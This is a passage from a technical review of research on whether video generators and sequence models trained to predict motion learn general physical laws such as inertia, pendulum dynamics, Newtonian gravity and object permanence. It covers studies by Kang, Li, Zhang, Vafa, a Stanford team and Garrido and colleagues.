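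The model favoured colour over each of the other attributes, with no exceptions in 1,400 tests against shape. Kang and colleagues tested all six pairs of attributes and ranked them from most to least likely to be preserved in a conflict: colour, size, velocity, shape. The ranking of size above velocity is less certain than the rest, because when they used a continuous range of sizes and speeds, the model preserved most new combinations of the two and favoured size only slightly, mainly at extreme values. In control runs with red balls alone, the model preserved extreme sizes and speeds accurately, so the changes came from the conflict between attributes.

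The order probably reflects the training loss. Recolouring a ball changes every pixel of it, while turning it into the square that just encloses it changes only the corners, an area about a quarter of the ball's. An error in colour therefore adds more to the loss than an error in shape. Kang and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the square with a ring, because turning a ring into a ball of the same colour changes many pixels. The model then stopped favouring colour over shape, and a red ring became either a red ball or a blue ring.

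These tests show that the models had learned neither inertia as a rule for all speeds nor that an object keeps its shape whatever its colour. Video generators in general may still be able to learn such rules. The models tested were small, and each of the simple-motion models was trained on one kind of event in synthetic scenes, so it had little need to learn a law that covers many settings. All but one of the models started from random weights. The exception was Stable Video Diffusion, a generator pretrained on internet video, which Kang and colleagues fine-tuned on uniform motion. Its errors were 0.051 inside the training range and 0.908 outside, both larger than those of a model trained from scratch.

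### Predicting from exact states

In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) built ten simulated tasks, including free fall, a simple pendulum, a bouncing ball and a spinning body, in which models receive exact positions and velocities instead of images. They trained four types of model on randomly generated episodes, gave each model ten true steps and measured its prediction error over the next 90.

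The model's design greatly affected its accuracy. On a task with a rotating body, a transformer's mean squared error was 0.023, while the error of MoSim, a model that learns the rate at which the state changes, was about 0.0000001. Laws of motion also describe how fast a state changes, so MoSim has their form built in. It had the lowest error on three of the four physical tasks in the main comparison, but the highest on the video games Boxing and Pong, where states often change abruptly. Its errors also grew exponentially in longer rollouts, because it predicts each state only from the previous one.

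A model's physical accuracy can vary greatly even when it has perfect information about the scene. However, the main comparison in *SmallWorlds* measures accuracy over time, not performance outside the training range, so it cannot distinguish a learned law from a good local approximation.

### A lamp hanging in an earthquake

Li and colleagues fine-tuned each of six pretrained image-to-video generators (Wan, Hunyuan, Helios, Cosmos, Kandinsky and SANA) on 5,206 twelve-second clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling while an earthquake shakes the building. The clips cover 91 earthquake records, 15 buildings, eight lamp shapes and five lengths. They kept the original weights fixed and trained small additions to them. The loss measured only how well the generator removed noise from the clips and had no physics terms. Before this training, none of the six generators produced a normal swing in any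 of 60 test cases.

At test time, a generator receives a first frame and the movement of the ceiling, and has to supply the movement of the lamp. The correct answer follows the equation of a pendulum with a moving support:

$$\ddot{\theta} = -\frac{g}{L_d}\sin\theta - \frac{\ddot{u}}{L_d}\cos\theta - 2\zeta\sqrt{\frac{g}{L_d}}\,\dot{\theta}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the lamp's angle from the vertical, $u$ is the horizontal position of the support, and each dot is a time derivative. $L_d$ is the length of a simple pendulum with the same period as the lamp. The $\zeta$ term is friction, which is very weak ($\zeta = 0.005$), the $\sin\theta$ term is gravity pulling the lamp back towards the vertical, and the $\ddot{u}$ term is the push from the accelerating ceiling.

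Li and colleagues divided the consequences of this equation and of the rigid rod into three tiers. When the swings are small, each tier matters less than the one before.

The first tier is resonance. At small angles $\sin\theta$ is almost equal to $\theta$, so the lamp has a fixed natural period, about 2.1 seconds for a length of 1.13 m. It moves with the ceiling when the shaking is slow, swings widely when the shaking matches its natural period, and barely responds when the shaking is much faster. All six generators reproduced this pattern, and their responses at resonance were within 6% of the true one.

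The second tier is the arc that the lamp follows. A rigid rod keeps the lamp on a circle, so a lamp at distance $D$ from its pivot rises by roughly $x^2/2D$ when it moves a distance $x$ to the side. With $D = 1$ m, a swing to 30° takes it 50 cm sideways and 13 cm up. The ceiling moves only horizontally, so nothing in the input specifies this rise. Five generators reproduced the rise. SANA's lamp rose at the right times but by the wrong amount.

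The third tier is the lengthening of the period in wide swings. Because $\sin\theta$ grows more slowly than $\theta$, gravity pulls a widely swinging lamp back less strongly than the small-angle formula implies. For a swing that starts at angle $\theta_0$, in radians, the period is

$$T \approx T_n\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16}\right),$$

where $T_n$ is the natural period. Between 10° and 60° the true period grows by 7.1%. To test this, Li and colleagues stopped the shaking and let the lamp swing freely from a chosen angle. Five generators reproduced the effect after seeing two seconds of earlier motion, with median values between 60% and 132% of the true lengthening. The pass mark was lenient, as a generator needed only to come closer to the true pendulum than to one whose period never changes.

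| Tier | Size in the training clips | Generators that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Resonance | The swing itself | 6 of 6 |
| Rise along the arc | 5.8% of the swing's squared displacement | 5 of 6 |
| Longer period in wide swings | 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement | 5 of 6, given two seconds of history |

This result challenges the idea that prediction training neglects weak regularities, because an effect that contributes so little to the loss should be among the last a model learns. Part of the explanation may be that one smooth function of the angle covers both narrow and wide swings, so the model doesn't have to learn the third tier separately. The training clips also included some wide swings, with about 1% of the two-second windows going beyond 45°, or roughly 300 windows if each clip contains six. The third tier therefore mainly tests what a model can learn from rare examples, and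 only partly whether it can generalize beyond them.

### Separating the law from the state

A pendulum's future motion depends on its position and velocity as well as its equation of motion. A single frame shows only the position, so Li and colleagues compared model predictions from one frame with predictions made after two seconds of video of the true motion, which also shows the velocity.

When given only a frame with the lamp at 60°, Hunyuan and Helios left it hanging motionless in the air. When given two seconds of history ending in the same position, both made it swing with a suitably longer period. Only Wan reproduced the longer period from a single frame, with three of the four random seeds. From 10° and 20°, all six generators made the lamp swing in nearly every trial.

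To test whether the generators had copied the period from the history, Li and colleagues also gave them a false history in which the lamp swung with a constant period. Most of the lengthening of the period remained, and the false history's influence faded within six seconds.

The comparison shows that most of the generators could continue a wide swing but not start one. A researcher who had tested only single frames would have seen success at small angles and failure at large ones, and might have blamed a missing law. The result doesn't rule out piecemeal learning, because a model also has to learn to read the initial state. Every training clip began with the lamp at rest and hanging straight down. A generator that learned "the lamp is still in the first frame" would leave a lamp that starts at 60° frozen there, much as Kang and colleagues' models carried over patterns from their training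 clips.

A model must also carry the state from one window of video to the next, which Li and colleagues call propagation. The generators produce two-second windows, and each new window starts from the last two seconds of generated video. Replacing that video with the true frames reduced the horizontal error two seconds later by 61–76%. Freezing the true history at its last frame, which kept the lamp's position but removed its motion, raised errors about tenfold. A long clip can therefore go wrong even when each window follows the pendulum equation fairly well.

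The weakest results concerned impacts. Li and colleagues trained one version of Wan on three systems together: the hanging object, a double pendulum and a block that rocks on the floor when the ground shakes. The model correctly timed the block's lift-off and made wider rocking take longer. A real block also loses speed abruptly each time it hits the floor, but the loss in the generated clips was only 31% of the true value. Neither more denoising steps nor a true history raised it to half. The video compressor preserved the loss almost exactly, so the error came from the generator.

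Li and colleagues suggest the reason may be that an impact is brief, whereas the effect that lengthens a pendulum's period acts throughout every swing. If so, a regularity's share of the displacement is a poor guide to whether a model will learn it, and how long the regularity acts may matter more.

### Training object permanence directly

Developers can train a model on clips that illustrate a physical principle instead of waiting for the principle to emerge. Zhang and colleagues did this with the 150 programs they wrote to render scenes of object permanence and solidity. They generated 10,000 clips from each program and fine-tuned Cosmos3-Nano, Nvidia's open model, on the resulting 1.5 million to produce PWM-WROP. Each clip stops just before the crucial event, such as a screen moving away, and the model has to generate what follows.

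Twenty people compared continuations from PWM-WROP and 13 other video models on 300 new clips. They saw the continuations in pairs and chose the better one overall, considering how well it matched the text prompt, how natural the motion looked and whether objects persisted. PWM-WROP came third overall. It came first among the four models that directly continue a given clip, and its lead over the second corresponds to winning about 78% of direct comparisons.

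This ranking does not show that the model learned object permanence as a general principle. The 300 test clips came from the same 150 programs as the training clips, two from each, so the test contained no unfamiliar kind of scene. To find out whether training on some tasks helps with others, Zhang and colleagues would have needed to keep some programs out of training, preferably a whole family such as moving containers, and test the model on those. They also did not score Cosmos3-Nano before fine-tuning, so even the gain on familiar tasks is unknown. The other 13 models differ from PWM-WROP in design as well as training.

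PWM-WROP ranked higher in some families of tests than in others. For permanence, it ranked first when a moving cover hid still objects, third for objects passing behind screens and third for containers. For solidity, it ranked second when a support disappeared, fifth when a barrier blocked the way and eighth in collisions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that permanence and solidity may need different internal representations.

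That conclusion is premature. Each family's ranking is based on 36 to 96 comparisons shared among 14 models, and a model's rank depends on how good its competitors are. The training clips may also have affected the rankings, because Zhang and colleagues animated the motion by hand instead of simulating it. Still, the low rank in collisions is consistent with the trouble Li and colleagues' model had with impacts, since both involve an abrupt change of motion on contact.

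### Whether the results conflict

The pendulum study disagrees most clearly with Kang and colleagues about lengths outside the training range. The training lamps had equivalent lengths of 0.81 to 1.51 m, and Li and colleagues also tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 m. They fitted the pendulum equation to each generated swing to find the length it implied. For Wan, Hunyuan and Helios, the implied length was always below 0.81 m for the shortest lamp and above 1.51 m for the longest. Wan's median error was at most 6.3%. A generator that imitated the nearest training case would have swung the shortest lamp as if it were 0.81 m long.

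The generators also took the length from the picture. They received the length as a number too, but a wrong number hardly changed the swing Wan generated. In scenes with two or three objects of different lengths, each object swung with its own period, although every training clip showed only one lamp.

The results may differ from those of Kang and colleagues partly because the lamp tests were closer to the training data. Kang and colleagues' fastest test balls moved 50% faster than any in training. The longest lamp was 17% longer than any in training, and its natural period was only 8% longer because the period depends on the square root of the length.

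Pretraining seems to matter more. Li and colleagues trained two further models on the same clips without a pretrained generator. On validation clips, these models made about half as much error as Wan, and with two seconds of history they also reproduced the longer period of wide swings. But they extrapolated to new lengths in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, while Wan succeeded in all 36. When shown three hanging objects, they merged them into one in the middle of the picture, where the lamp had always been in training. This is close to what Kang and colleagues observed, although the same study also contains the opposing result.

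But pretraining does not guarantee extrapolation, since Stable Video Diffusion was also pretrained and scored poorly. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned that older generator for 300,000 steps on flat shapes that looked nothing like internet video. Li and colleagues left Wan's original weights unchanged and trained only the added components, for about 37,000 updates. No experiment has yet isolated which of these differences explains the different results. Pretraining also weakens the control over training data that motivates this kind of study. Nobody knows how many swinging objects appeared in Wan's pretraining data before it was trained on earthquakes.

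The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Small models trained on one narrow kind of motion can predict it almost perfectly without learning a rule that holds at other speeds, while large pretrained generators can learn regularities that hold across new lengths, objects, earthquakes and backgrounds. Wan even animated a lamp in a real photograph so that it swung with roughly the correct period.

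However, all of these successes involve one family of scenes, in which something hangs from a moving support. The version of Wan that handled three systems was trained on all three, with an identifying label and a small set of extra weights for each. Li and colleagues did not train it on hanging lamps and then test it on rocking blocks. Zhang and colleagues likewise tested the same kinds of scene they had used in training.

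Kang and colleagues come closest to testing transfer between kinds of event. They trained a model on clips of collisions and clips of balls bouncing off a wall, then gave it scenes that required both. The model usually combined the two correctly if red balls had appeared in both sets of clips. If the bouncing clips had contained no red balls, the red ball in the combined scene sometimes vanished after the collision, even though red balls had survived every collision in training.

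A generator could pass all three tiers without any knowledge that would help it predict the fall of a dropped ball. Gravity enters the pendulum equation only through the ratio $g/L_d$, which sets the period, so the generator could pass by learning how quickly a lamp of a given length swings and how the period grows with the angle. To test for a shared principle of gravity, researchers could adapt a generator on swinging lamps alone and measure whether its predictions of falling objects improve.

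## Whether knowledge of orbits carries over to forces

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained on planetary positions to predict orbits could use what it had learned on a related task. They gave it a few examples of another quantity, such as the gravitational force on a planet, and examined how it filled in the missing values. In Newtonian mechanics, the same state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies) determines both a planet's next position and the force on it, so a model that represents this state should need few examples.

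### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues check which inputs the model treats alike, rather than whether its answers are right. Their method, the inductive bias probe, starts from a function $\phi$ that assigns a state to each input. They fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each of several small artificial datasets, then compare each copy's predictions on new inputs.

The simplest case has a finite number of states and outputs of 0 or 1. Let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the prediction for input $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The measure of respecting state, R-IB, is the probability that two inputs in the same state get the same prediction. The measure of distinguishing state, D-IB, is the probability that two inputs in different states get different predictions:

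$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

As an example, imagine a walker who starts at position 1 on a short line and at each step moves left, moves right or stays. The sequences "right, left" and "stay, stay" both end at position 1, while "right" and "stay, right" both end at position 2. Each dataset assigns 0 or 1 to each position at random. Suppose four fine-tuned copies make these predictions:

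| Copy | Right, left (position 1) | Stay, stay (position 1) | Right (position 2) | Stay, right (position 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each row allows two comparisons within a position. Seven of the eight agree, so R-IB is 0.875. Ten of the 16 comparisons between positions disagree, so D-IB is 0.625. If copy 3 had predicted 1 for both routes to position 1, R-IB would have been 1 and D-IB 0.5. We would expect these values from a learner that uses only position, because the random labels of two positions match half the time. A model that always answered 0 would also have an R-IB of 1, but its D-IB would be 0. Vafa and colleagues rescale their results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

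Orbital states vary continuously, so for orbits they measure how close two predictions are, averaged over the fine-tuned copies:

$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat m_D(x_i) - \hat m_D(x_j))^2\big].$$

They compute the same quantity for an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state. If the model extrapolates from the Newtonian state, its predictions for two inputs should be similar whenever the oracle's are.

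### From positions to forces

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on data from ten million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets. Half of the sequences recorded positions weekly and half every six months. The researchers divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins, and the transformer learned to predict the next bins.

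On new solar systems, the transformer's $R^2$ was above 0.9999. A high $R^2$ is easy to reach here, since the published baseline errors imply that repeating the last position would score about 0.998. But when predicting one step ahead, the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this baseline's, and at 100 steps ahead it was about 1,000 times smaller.

The model did much worse on the inductive bias probe. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of it, each on 100 examples whose outputs were linear functions of the Newtonian state. The copies made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

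The researchers next fine-tuned the model to predict force vectors for the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted poorly, even though the Sun's gravity always pulls a planet towards the Sun. An oracle that predicted each force from the two labelled points with the most similar states did well, so the labels were sufficient for a learner that knew the state.

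Finally, they fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems with a single planet. To find the law underlying the predictions, they ran symbolic regression on five samples of them. Symbolic regression is an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and star, and $r$ is the distance between them.

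| Predictions | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Oracle, all five samples | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ |
| Transformer, sample 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r - 0.24)} + 1.45\right) \cdot \frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| Transformer, sample 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Transformer, sample 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| Transformer, sample 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| Transformer, sample 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

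Three of the transformer's formulas don't include distance. Vafa and colleagues call each sample a galaxy and conclude that the model applies a different law to each one. This is their main reason for calling its knowledge piecemeal.

The table doesn't support that conclusion well, because each "galaxy" was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set. Even if the model used one law for heavy stars and another for light ones, every draw would contain roughly the same mixture of the two, so the formulas should have agreed. More probably, no short formula fits the predictions, and the search finds a different poor fit each time. The experiment shows convincingly that the model's predictions don't follow Newton's law. To show that the model uses several laws, the researchers would have to sort the test systems by a physical property, such as the star's mass, and find a stable formula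 within each group.

Another difficulty is that the force on a planet is proportional to the planet's own mass, which barely affects its path around a much heavier star. Even someone who knew Newton's laws perfectly could not work out this mass from the orbit, but the oracle was given it. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two labelled points from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. In the solar-system test, they scaled each planet's forces to a maximum of one, which removes the effect of its mass.

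They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move. The formula it produced, $m_1 e^{-r}$, falls with distance but is still wrong, so hidden masses can't be the whole explanation.

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller version of the force test on three language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt described the orbit but did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor, though the formulas fitted to them were simpler than those fitted to the transformer's predictions. These models have certainly read Newton's law, so knowing a law in words does not ensure that a model recognizes when it applies. All three models date from 2025, and newer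 ones may do better.

### What the board-game results add

The probe also gave weak results outside physics. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on random walks like the one in the example above and on moves from the board game Othello. The predicted moves were almost always legal, but for a walk with five positions, the transformer scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. For Othello, it scored 0.70 and 0.62.

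In Othello, the networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for other pairs. A network can predict a legal move if it knows which moves are legal, so it could do the task without learning the full board. If the planetary model behaves similarly, it may have learned one consistent description of orbits that is enough to predict positions but leaves out information needed to predict forces.

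A network can score low on the probe even if pretraining taught it something useful for other tasks. When Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to report whether black or white had more tiles, the one pretrained on Othello moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights.

### Tokens, noise and the length of the window

*From Kepler to Newton*, a paper from Stanford University, traces the failure with orbits to choices in the model's design. The first is dividing space into bins. A transformer treats bin numbers as arbitrary labels, each with its own list of numbers called an embedding. Two neighbouring bins are only 0.014 AU apart, but their embeddings start out random, so the model has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

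The Stanford team searched the embeddings of Vafa and colleagues' trained model for a direction along which the bins lined up in their true order. The best direction matched the true coordinates with an $R^2$ of about 0.86. The model had learned the rough layout of space but not the detail, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. The team argues that a model with such a poor map cannot calculate distances, and so cannot calculate gravity.

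This can't be quite right, because the model predicts positions very accurately and must therefore represent them accurately in some form. The team concedes that the map might be stored nonlinearly. Later layers may also repair it. But a scrambled map would probably be harder to use than a clean one for a force predictor trained on a few labels.

To see what determines the quality of the map, the team trained small transformers on points that oscillate along a line. With $D$ training tokens and $V$ bins, the map's error followed

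$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. With 7,000 bins, adding data helped less as the dataset approached 100 million tokens, and cutting the number of bins to 128 helped far more than adding data.

Feeding the model continuous coordinates avoids the problem, because the inputs already contain the map. The Stanford team tried this on simulated ellipses around a single fixed star. Small errors built up during rollouts, and the predicted planets often fell into the star or flew away. The team fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the model to recover from its mistakes. A noise level of 0.1 worked best on orbits whose semi-major axes (half the longest diameter) ranged from 0.5 to 2.

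With the best settings for each method, continuous coordinates gave smaller errors than bins at every training set size. Without noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than bins on large training sets, which may be why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better.

Accurate prediction still did not lead the model to Newton's laws. The outcome depended on the context length, the number of past positions available to the model. The team tested whether linear probes could read the gravitational force and the parameters that define the ellipse from the network's activations.

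| Context length | $R^2$ for force | $R^2$ for ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The team calls the short-context model Newtonian and the long-context model Keplerian, because the long-context model seems to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve. Models with intermediate context lengths gave intermediate results. The Keplerian model made more accurate predictions, since fitting a curve to many points averages out errors in individual points.

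### What a short window builds in

A context of two positions supplies part of the answer. For a planet at position $\mathbf r_t$, measured from a star of mass $M$, Newton's law gives approximately

$$\mathbf r_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-1} - \Delta t^2\, \frac{GM\,\mathbf r_t}{|\mathbf r_t|^3},$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between observations and $G$ is the gravitational constant. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last is the acceleration due to gravity, which is proportional to the force. A network that sees only two positions has to compute this term, or something very close to it, to predict accurately. By limiting the context, the Stanford team told the network that the future depends only on the present position and velocity. The network still had to discover how the pull varies with distance.

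The experiment also depended on every planet orbiting the same star. A planet's velocity can be calculated from two positions, but the star's mass cannot, because it takes at least one more position to see how strongly the path bends. Vafa and colleagues used stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses, so a model given only two positions could not have solved their original task without extra information.

The fixed star also makes the probe scores harder to interpret. When $GM$ is known, position and velocity determine the whole ellipse, and position alone determines the acceleration. Both models therefore had enough information to compute both sets of quantities, which may be why even the lower scores are about 0.9. The scores measure how easily each quantity can be read from a network, and are only indirect evidence of which quantities the network uses.

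### Whether fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that Vafa and colleagues' test may erase the knowledge it is meant to detect. Fine-tuning changes all the model's weights, and a small, uniform dataset can make the model discard features it would need elsewhere. Internò and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe on the unchanged model, testing both on orbits with parameters outside the pretraining range.

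| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged model | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 | 82% |

After full fine-tuning, speed and distance from the star were harder to read from the model's deeper layers, while mass was as easy to read as before. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

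This is good evidence that the original model contained more information about forces than its fine-tuned predictions suggested, but weaker evidence that it had learned Newton's law. The probe's force estimates were wrong by a quarter on average. The formula that best described them added a $1/r^2$ term to another function of distance and star mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies the masses by $1/r^2$.

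The complaint about narrow data applies more to the solar-system test than to the table of force laws. Vafa and colleagues say they drew the systems for that table from the same wide range of star masses used in pretraining, and the model still failed.

Linear probes and fine-tuning also measure different things. A linear probe can find information that the model would not use when learning a new task, and Vafa and colleagues wanted to know what the model would use. If a little fine-tuning replaces the relevant features with a shortcut, the model has no strong inductive bias towards Newtonian mechanics, whatever its activations contained beforehand. But fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In a simulated supernova that none of Internò and colleagues' models predicted well, a probe on the frozen model found almost no trace of the gas's internal energy, while full fine-tuning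 reached a correlation of 0.71, apparently because the model learned the task from the labels.

### Prediction or design

Some failures to recover a law come from the data, and changing the model's design would not fix them. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a planet on a circular orbit. An inverse-square force and a force that grows in proportion to distance can produce the same circle at the same speed, so no recording of that orbit, however long or accurate, could show which force was acting. Starting the planet from rest at twice the radius would distinguish them, because the second force would initially pull it eight times as hard as the first.

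This ambiguity can't explain Vafa and colleagues' result, because their systems contained orbits of many sizes. Under a force proportional to distance, all the planets of one star would take the same time to complete an orbit, but in the training data these times differ. The data were therefore enough to distinguish the two laws, though not to determine each planet's mass.

Changes to the design and the training objective affect the results. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) kept the 7,000 bins and the next-token objective but also trained the transformer to report each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Across five training runs, the mean squared error of the model's generated positions fell from 0.86 to 0.14 AU², even though it did not use the extra output when generating. The effect on learning forces was mixed, so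 better orbit forecasts do not guarantee better transfer.

Another change helped more with forces. Christou and colleagues recorded each planet's position relative to its star and trained the model to predict how its internal representation of the planet would change from one observation to the next. They then fine-tuned it on 25 force labels per orbit. They measured the cosine of the angle between predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The average rose from 0.34 in the plain model to 0.54. Without new labels, it was 0.51 on more elongated orbits and 0.41 when they doubled the star's mass. These results come from a single pretraining run and are still poor, since a cosine of 0.54 corresponds to a predicted force 57° off the direction of the star.

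Models trained only to predict can therefore learn useful information about forces. Li and colleagues' pendulum generators also followed a law of motion, although their loss had no physics term. But prediction loss does not favour Newton's law over other rules that predict equally well. In the Stanford experiments, it favoured the Keplerian model whenever the context was long enough to fit an ellipse.

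If a model trained on orbits fails to predict forces, that is therefore weak evidence for piecemeal learning unless researchers can rule out that the model learned a general rule like Kepler's. The Stanford team examined only the embeddings of Vafa and colleagues' model, so it is unclear whether that model also fits ellipses.

None of these studies tests whether a model trained on orbits can predict any other kind of motion. The Stanford team suggests that a Newtonian model should work in situations far outside its training data, but did not test its own model on such a situation or fine-tune it to predict forces. Yuan and Liu's release from rest would be a suitable test for both of the Stanford team's models. A planet that starts from rest falls straight towards the star, a path very different from the ellipses in the training data. The force law is unchanged, so a Newtonian model should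 predict the fall correctly at distances covered by its training data, while a Keplerian model would probably predict an orbit instead.

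## Surprise tests on models trained on natural video

Ordinary video contains many kinds of events, so a model trained on it should be more likely to learn shared principles than one trained only on coloured balls or swinging lamps. Researchers can't control everything in the training data, but they can test the model on scenes that look unlike it. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido and colleagues at Meta did this with V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. They trained it on footage such as cooking tutorials and sports clips, then measured its surprise at possible and impossible events without training it further.

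### How a surprise score works

V-JEPA processes a short window of video, usually 16 frames. It encodes the first $C$ frames, called the context, and predicts the features of the next $M$ frames. Surprise is the distance between the predicted features and the observed ones:

$$S_t = \lVert p(f(V_{t:t+C})) - g(V_{t:t+C+M}) \rVert_1.$$

Here $V_{t:t+C}$ is the context starting at frame $t$, $f$ is the encoder, $p$ is the predictor, and $g$ is the slowly updated copy of the encoder. The copy processes the whole window, but the calculation uses only its features for the last $M$ frames. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. Repeating the calculation as the window moves forward two frames at a time gives a curve of surprise over time.

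Researchers reduce this curve to one number by taking its average or its maximum. In a pairwise test, they treat the video with the higher number as the impossible one, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

A pairwise test doesn't measure how much the surprise differs between the two videos. In the object permanence scenes of IntPhys, a benchmark of simple simulated scenes, V-JEPA's average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones. The gap within a pair averaged only 0.008, but V-JEPA could still identify the impossible video in nearly every pair because its surprise was nearly always higher.

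### Results by principle

Garrido and colleagues used three benchmarks. IntPhys uses simulated videos to test permanence, continuity and shape constancy (objects don't spontaneously change shape). GRASP is also simulated but covers more principles, including gravity, support and collision. InfLevel uses real footage. The largest V-JEPA model chose correctly in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL-72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did only slightly better than untrained networks.

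To get results for each principle, the researchers trained five copies of a smaller V-JEPA on about 15 years of tutorial videos and compared them with 20 untrained networks. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Benchmark | Principle | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 83.7 | 51.7 |
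| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| GRASP | Colour constancy, solidity, collision | No significant gain | |
| InfLevel | Object permanence | 72.1 | 52.5 |
| InfLevel | Gravity, solidity | No significant gain | |

The results on object permanence are the best evidence that V-JEPA learned a general principle. It beat the untrained networks on all three benchmarks, even though one uses real footage and the other two use simulations that differ in design. On solidity, V-JEPA did not significantly outperform the untrained networks on either benchmark that tests it.

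Garrido and colleagues suggest that V-JEPA does poorly on solidity and collision because interactions between objects are rare in its training videos. This fits the argument that prediction training neglects rare events, but they didn't count how often such interactions occur. Tutorials contain plenty of contact, though presumably more between hands and objects than between two freely moving objects. Garrido and colleagues also mention the low frame rate, which was five frames per second on GRASP. At that rate, a ball can strike another and bounce away between two frames. But the frame rate seems less likely to explain the collision result, because the impossible outcome, a ball that stays still after being hit, remains visible long after the contact.

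### Gravity in GRASP and InfLevel

V-JEPA succeeds on the gravity tests in GRASP and fails on those in InfLevel. The two benchmarks test different things under the name "gravity", so the mixed results may not mean that the model's competence is patchy.

GRASP's gravity scenes are simpler than its support scenes. In a gravity scene, an object is in the air with nothing under it and should fall. In a support scene, an object might slide off a platform and should then fall. Some videos belong to both categories, and Garrido and colleagues count them in both scores. V-JEPA's near-perfect result on support may therefore have raised its gravity score. For example, if a third of the gravity videos were also support videos, and V-JEPA got 98.1% of those right, its score on the other gravity videos would be about 63%.

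These scenes also test only whether an object falls. A model could pass without having learned that falling objects speed up, or that fast and slow objects accelerate downward at the same rate.

In InfLevel's gravity scenes, an object drops into a cup and either stays inside or passes through and bounces on the table. Which outcome is possible depends on whether the cup has a bottom, and only an earlier clip shows that. In the solidity scenes, an earlier clip similarly shows whether part of a cylinder's back is missing.

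Garrido and colleagues attribute the InfLevel failures to this need to remember an earlier event. V-JEPA's window on InfLevel covered 5.3 seconds, and a model that no longer has the earlier clip can do no better than chance, even if it has learned about gravity. V-JEPA did well on the object permanence scenes, which don't require an earlier clip.

To test their explanation, the researchers relabelled the videos as if every cup had a bottom and every cylinder were intact. V-JEPA's scores rose significantly, but so did those of untrained networks, which suggests that the new labels made the task easy for a reason unrelated to physics. In the relabelled gravity scenes, the object comes to rest in the cup in the possible video and bounces across the table in the impossible one. A bouncing object is harder to predict, so it produces more surprise even in an untrained network.

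The memory requirement is therefore enough to explain the failure, but the relabelling doesn't show that V-JEPA would pass if it could remember the cup. The InfLevel result is weak evidence about whether V-JEPA's knowledge of gravity is piecemeal. Even a success would not depend on knowledge of gravity alone, because a model would also need to understand that a solid base blocks a falling object.

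### A harder benchmark

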